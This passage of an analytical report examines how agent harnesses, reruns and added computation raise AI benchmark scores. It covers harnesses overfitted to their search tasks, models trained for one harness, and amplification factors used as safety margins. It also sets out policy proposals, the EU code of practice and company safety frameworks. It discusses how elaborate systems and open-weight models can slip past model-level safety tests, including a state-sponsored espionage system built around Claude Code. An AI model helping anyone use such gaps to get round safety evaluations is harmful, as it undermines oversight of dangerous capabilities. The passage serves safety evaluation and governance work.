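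Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for harnesses and to report results. They say this is standard practice on Terminal-Bench and that setting tasks aside would have left too few to guide the search. They also checked the new harnesses for text copied from the tasks. That check would catch hard-coded answers, but not a harness that scored highest by chance or a setting that happens to suit these tasks.

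The winning harness can score too high because its runs were lucky or because it fits the particular tasks. Running it again on the same tasks corrects only for lucky runs. Correcting for both requires *held-out* tasks, which played no part in the search or the selection, and the baseline has to run on them too. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, warns about studies that use the same tasks to generate changes, select them and report the result.

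Lee and colleagues did hold out tasks in their other experiments. In text classification, the best score during the search was 56.7%, and the selected harness scored 48.6% on the held-out examples. That was 7.7 points better than ACE, the best harness designed by hand. On nine datasets from outside the search, the lead shrank to 2.9 points. In mathematics, a harness that looks up similar solved problems raised the scores of five models by an average of 4.7 points on new problems, and four of those models were not used in the search. But ordinary keyword search raised them by 3.4 points, so the optimisation contributed only 1.3 points.

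#### New models are not new tasks

Lin and colleagues also searched and scored on the same tasks, and their harness went from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2. They then tested it without further changes with other models and on another benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the original harness, a difference of two tasks in 500, but used 12% fewer tokens.

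Lin and colleagues conclude that the harness contains general engineering experience. The gains with other models don't show this, because a harness fitted to 89 particular tasks would help any model on those tasks. SWE-bench is the relevant test, and there the harness barely improved the success rate. There may have been less room for improvement, since a bare command line already did well.

A harness carries over better when the new task is closer to the original one. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes harnesses optimised for one programming language and used on another. They helped in 18 of 20 cases and, on average, achieved 63% of the gain from a harness optimised for the target language.

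Holding out half of a small benchmark leaves too few tasks to reliably detect anything but large differences. With a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench, it is more practical to search on the whole benchmark and report the result on a different one, as Lin and colleagues did.

### Models trained for one harness

The model can also be fitted to the harness. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) compares the SWE-bench Verified scores of two versions of a model, one trained in a fixed harness and the other trained while the harness's tools were being improved.

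| | Original harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the original | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Trained as the harness improved | 52.8% | 57.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the improved harness alone adds 2.0 points and the new training alone adds 0.6, but together they add 5.4. The Shapley values are 3.4 for the harness and 2.0 for the training. In the original harness, the newly trained model scores 4.8 points lower than in the improved one on SWE-bench Verified, 7.7 lower on a multilingual version of the benchmark and 4.7 lower on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Verified, it loses most of its advantage in the original harness but still does no worse there than the model without the new training.

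Other experiments found larger losses. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a model trained with one set of tool formats scored 77.9% with those formats, 74.8% after a mild change and 53.0% after a stronger one. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports that a trained model can fail most tasks when only the presentation changes and every correct decision stays the same.

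Training can also make a model perform worse both with and without its harness. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes a run that trained a model and its harness in turns, so each adapted to a version of the other that then changed. Between two checkpoints, the model's success rate without the learned harness fell from 82.5% to 48.0%. Adding the harness lowered the score by 4 points at the earlier checkpoint and by 17 at the later one.

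This complicates any comparison of harnesses with a fixed model, because the harness the model trained in has an advantage. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* describes a case in which letting the model send several clicks at once hurt the existing model's performance. But the model did better after further training with this change than after further training in the old harness. A developer who can retrain the model should therefore not reject a new harness based on the old model's score.

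It is less clear how much commercial models depend on their makers' harnesses. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tested how well models improve other harnesses when working in a shared harness or in their maker's own. Models did better in the shared harness in 11 of 20 comparisons and better in their maker's own in the other nine. On GAIA, however, both GPT models did clearly better in Codex, OpenAI's harness.

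Training a model in many harnesses seems to reduce its dependence on any one of them, with little loss in performance. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 10.5 points higher across varied harnesses and 3.6 points higher in Claude Code than one trained in a single harness, and only 0.2 points lower in that single harness. Outsiders rarely know which harnesses a developer used in training, so they should test a model in at least one harness from its maker and one from someone else.

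## What the measurements mean for safety evaluation and regulation

A developer can test a new model in several harnesses before release, but others may build new ones afterward. Goemans and colleagues point out, for example, that in autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code for cyber espionage. Tests of a bare model, or of a model in a mediocre harness, can miss what such a system makes possible. Developers therefore need a margin between the score they measure and the score they consider dangerous, and they can use a measured amplification factor to set it.

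### Turning a factor into a safety margin

Suppose a company wants stronger safeguards in place before anyone can use its new model to build a system that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Its previous model solved 10% in the company's own test harness, and a year after release it solved 20% in the best outside harness. That is an amplification factor of 2, with the company's harness as the baseline. If the factor is the same for the new model, the company should act once the model scores 60 / 2 = 30% in its own tests.

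But the company has no particular reason to expect the ratio of scores to stay constant. The same two scores give quite different alert levels if another measure stays constant instead.

| What stays constant | Value for the old model | Score at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of scores | 2.0 | 30% |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 40% |
| Difference in points | 10 | 50% |
| Share of the remaining gap closed | 11% | 55% |

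A new model that scored 45% would need the safeguards if the ratio or the odds ratio stays constant, but not if the difference or the share of the gap does. The company can't tell from one old model's data which of these stays constant. It would need results for several models of different strength.

Chance adds more uncertainty. On a 100-task test, the factor comes from comparing 10 solved tasks with 20, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 4.1. A cautious company would use the upper end and act at about 15%. That would protect it against an unlucky measurement, but it would also restrict many models that nobody could have made dangerous. More test tasks would narrow the interval and reduce this tradeoff.

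The factor also has to be measured from the harness the company uses in its tests. A factor measured from a bare prompt, like the 6.7 for GPT-4 Turbo, includes gains that a decent test harness already provides, so it would make the margin too wide.

### Factors that don't carry over

The CORE-Bench results show how a factor measured on an older model can mislead. If this benchmark measured a dangerous ability and the threshold were 60%, a developer testing in CORE-Agent would have found Claude Opus 4.5 well below it, at 42%. In Claude Code, the same model scored 78%. The developer would have had no reason to expect a gain from switching, because the older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. Even allowing for a factor of 1.4 would have raised the estimate only to about 59%, still below the threshold.

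Checking each step of a task also multiplies the success rate by a larger factor when the task has more steps. A real cyberattack may take many more steps than a test task, so a safety margin based on the factor measured on short tasks could be too small.

An old factor can also be too large. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, shortening the history multiplied scores by 4.6 with a small context window, but by only 1.06 with a window four times as large. A developer who applied the 4.6 to a newer model with a large context window would raise a false alarm. It is safest to measure the factor again for each new model, on long tasks and with harnesses from outside the company, and to repeat the measurement after release.

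### How system techniques move into the model

Factors also change because developers train models to do what the surrounding system used to do. Schiestle and Imbrie trace several cases, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two into a single network and learned without human games. It overtook its predecessors after 72 hours of training on four specialised chips and beat AlphaGo 100 to 0. AlphaGo had used 48 such chips and trained for months.

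Language models have followed a similar path. OpenAI, for example, trained o1 to reason step by step. Retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering, traditionally use one component to find the documents and another to write the answer. OneGen, from researchers at Ant Group, does both with one model, and Cohere trained its Command R models specifically for retrieval systems.

Safety techniques can also move from the surrounding system into the model. Researchers first steered models by adjusting their internal activity at runtime, which requires an extra component. They later trained a related mechanism, called circuit breakers, into the model to interrupt harmful output. Circuit breakers withstood attacks better than refusal training did and reduced helpfulness relatively little.

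When a model learns to do what a technique in the surrounding system used to do, its score alone rises toward the system's score. Suppose a model solves 20% of some dangerous tasks alone and 40% in a system, and its successor solves 38% alone and 40% in the same system. The amplification factor has fallen from 2 to 1.05, but the system is as dangerous as before, and now anyone who can write a prompt gets nearly all of its ability. A small factor is therefore no evidence of safety. Applying the old factor to the new model would also be wrong, since it would predict a system score of 76% when the actual score is 40%.

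This pattern is useful to forecasters because a bare model may later achieve what a good system achieves today. Schiestle and Imbrie suggest watching the communities that build systems for early signs of frontier models' future capabilities.

The gap may also reopen. Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions, such as basic tools, to help less as models improve, but think complex systems with many tools and steps can gain more from a better model. If so, a developer will find it easier to anticipate ordinary uses of its model than the most elaborate ones.

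### The case for rules that reach beyond the model

Most current safety rules concern the model. The developer tests it, decides how dangerous it is and adds safeguards. Goemans and colleagues argue that this works less well as more of the gain comes from outside the base model. It can fail in three ways: developers may not discover an ability, they may not restrain one they have discovered, or the harm from a missed ability may grow. The paper concentrates on the first.

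Extra computation at answering time is a problem partly because it helps weaker models catch up. With a method called recursive self-aggregation, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, so an attacker who can get the help they need from such a model doesn't have to get past a company's safeguards.

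Harnesses raise a different difficulty because they are cheap to build compared with training a model, and others can freely copy a good design once it is published. Restricted assets, such as classified data, are a narrower problem because few organisations have them.

Goemans and colleagues propose several changes:

- *Tests with a stated attacker.* Instead of looking for a model's absolute limit, developers should ask what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time.
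- *Monitoring after release.* Developers should watch agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques, and test released models again when one appears.
- *Forecasting.* Researchers should estimate how far a model's score could still rise, though such forecasts aren't yet reliable enough for safety decisions to depend on them.
- *Duties for some system builders.* A company whose system is significantly more capable than its base model should test the system and add safeguards, much as model developers do now.

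Specifying the attacker makes the test measurable because it sets the budget for finding the best system. A developer could give a small team two months and $50,000, then report the best score on held-out tasks. That score would still be a lower bound, and Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may not anticipate everything outsiders will do.

Monitoring leaderboards requires allowing for chance. On a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench, the best of 60 equally good harnesses can look about 6 points better than it is by chance. A new record is therefore often no cause for concern, though it is a reason to run that harness on the dangerous tasks, with reruns.

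A law that imposes a duty for "significantly more capable" systems must define the baseline they are compared with. Almost every coding agent would qualify if the baseline were a single prompt. The gains over a plain loop are smaller. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.6 times as high in SWE-agent as in a plain loop, and mature coding harnesses now often differ by a point or two. The plain loop seems the better legal baseline, because anyone can build one and the builder would be responsible only for what the system adds to it.

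Some other proposals don't depend on finding the system builders. Cloud companies could look for unusual spikes in computation combined with signs of dangerous content, if they can do so without violating customers' privacy. Governments can also make society harder to attack. The United States, for instance, is requiring federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen their orders, which would hinder someone trying to make a pathogen no matter how capable their AI system is.

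### The case for keeping the focus on the model

The base model still limits what any system can do. Many of the most striking systems, including Google's Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so companies that control access to those models can prevent much of the harm.

Several experiments support this view. Changing the model mattered far more than changing the harness on Liu and Han's hard tasks and across Shi and colleagues' 54 benchmarks. If good harnesses are mostly interchangeable, a developer who tests a model in one of them will usually get results close to what outsiders can achieve.

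Oversight of system builders may also be unworkable. Training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies do it, and regulators know who they are, but anyone can write a harness. Popular harnesses change so often that an inspection would soon be out of date, and criminals won't submit theirs. Rules for thousands of builders could create a lot of paperwork and use up the time of the few people qualified to test frontier models.

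Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, acknowledging that rules for organisations can turn into box-ticking and that monitoring cloud services faces legal, technical and commercial obstacles. They reply that the number of people who can do harm matters, as well as the ability of the best system. If better harnesses let cheap models do what only the best models could do before, many more people can build something dangerous, even though the most dangerous system may be no worse. They want to add to the rules for models, not replace them, and they think it would be a mistake to start preparing only after those rules have failed.

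Some evidence supports this reply. On a few computer games, a weaker model in the harness from *LongHorizon-Harness* matched Claude Opus 4.7 in an older harness. Rules based on a model's abilities would also have missed Riegler and colleagues' system, which used a model that fits on a laptop to find every planted flaw in a small program.

The reply is weaker on enforcement, because it doesn't explain how regulators would apply duties to builders who want to stay hidden. Also, nine of the paper's eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would share some of its present responsibilities with other companies under the proposal. The most workable version would probably put duties on the few firms that openly sell unusually capable systems for coding, AI research or cybersecurity, and leave everyone else under existing law.

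### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A harness adds nothing to that number. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) recognises that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through scaffolding. The threshold may also become too broad. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

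That code is part of a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies can show compliance in another way, but they still have to meet the Act's obligations. These have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

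The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for models with systemic risk, already contains much of what Goemans and colleagues want from model developers.

| Proposal | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Tests with a stated attacker | Elicitation at least as good as that of the relevant misusers, with tools and harnesses like those expected in use |
| Monitoring after release | Continued collection of information about the model's abilities and effects; public leaderboards and software repositories are among the suggested sources |
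| Forecasting | Estimates of when the company will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far |
| Duties for system builders | None; the chapter applies to providers of models, not systems |

The chapter does, however, require model providers to consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Providers that sell systems containing their own model must also monitor the model inside those systems.

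The code requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but the code requires only that it be "appropriate" and gives no number or formula. A company could justify its margin with a measured factor for how much a system adds to the model. Companies must also report how they elicited the model's abilities and under what foreseeable conditions their safety argument would fail. A clear example of such a condition would be a new harness that doubles the score on a specified test.

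Under the code, testers should have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering help to fix bugs that lower the score. The OpenClaw adapter, which raised a score from 19% to 71%, shows why engineering help is important. For most risks, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period under the code, but outsiders can keep trying for as long as they have access to the model.

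If new tools, more computation or a new use in a system seriously undermines the safety argument, the company must update its report. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the company may have to restrict or withdraw the model. It can do this with a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

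### What the companies promise

Company safety policies commonly include testing a model in ways that avoid underestimating it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies differ in how much they disclose about this testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included flexible token limits for cyber tasks and results over five attempts for some tasks on biological and other weapons. Such results show part of what extra computation can add, but not what a better harness would add.

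Some policies mention a safety buffer without explaining its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for how it accounts for improvements after training. The framework allowed the company to lower its alert threshold if progress made the buffer inadequate, but the reviewers wanted to know which improvements the company had tested and what forecasts it had made.

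OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet EU and Californian law. The framework treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because harnesses and elicitation methods keep improving. Its highest tier for cyberattacks describes a model with tools, so that threshold already applies to a system rather than to the model alone. The framework promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model was.

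OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, the level that calls for its strictest precautions. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, as well as urgent work on safeguards throughout training. Acting when an ability can't be ruled out is sensible when elicitation is uncertain, but it still depends on tests good enough to raise the doubt.

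Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a release under standard safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) version in effect since July instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The new approach leaves room to consider new kinds of systems, but makes it harder for outsiders to check in advance what result would change the company's decision.

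Anthropic's policy requires a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, so each report can take account of harnesses that have appeared since the last one. Anthropic will publish an earlier analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses much greater risks. The policy does not require an early analysis of a powerful new harness for an existing public model, so that analysis could wait for the next regular report. The EU code would require an update within a reasonable time if the harness seriously undermined the safety argument.
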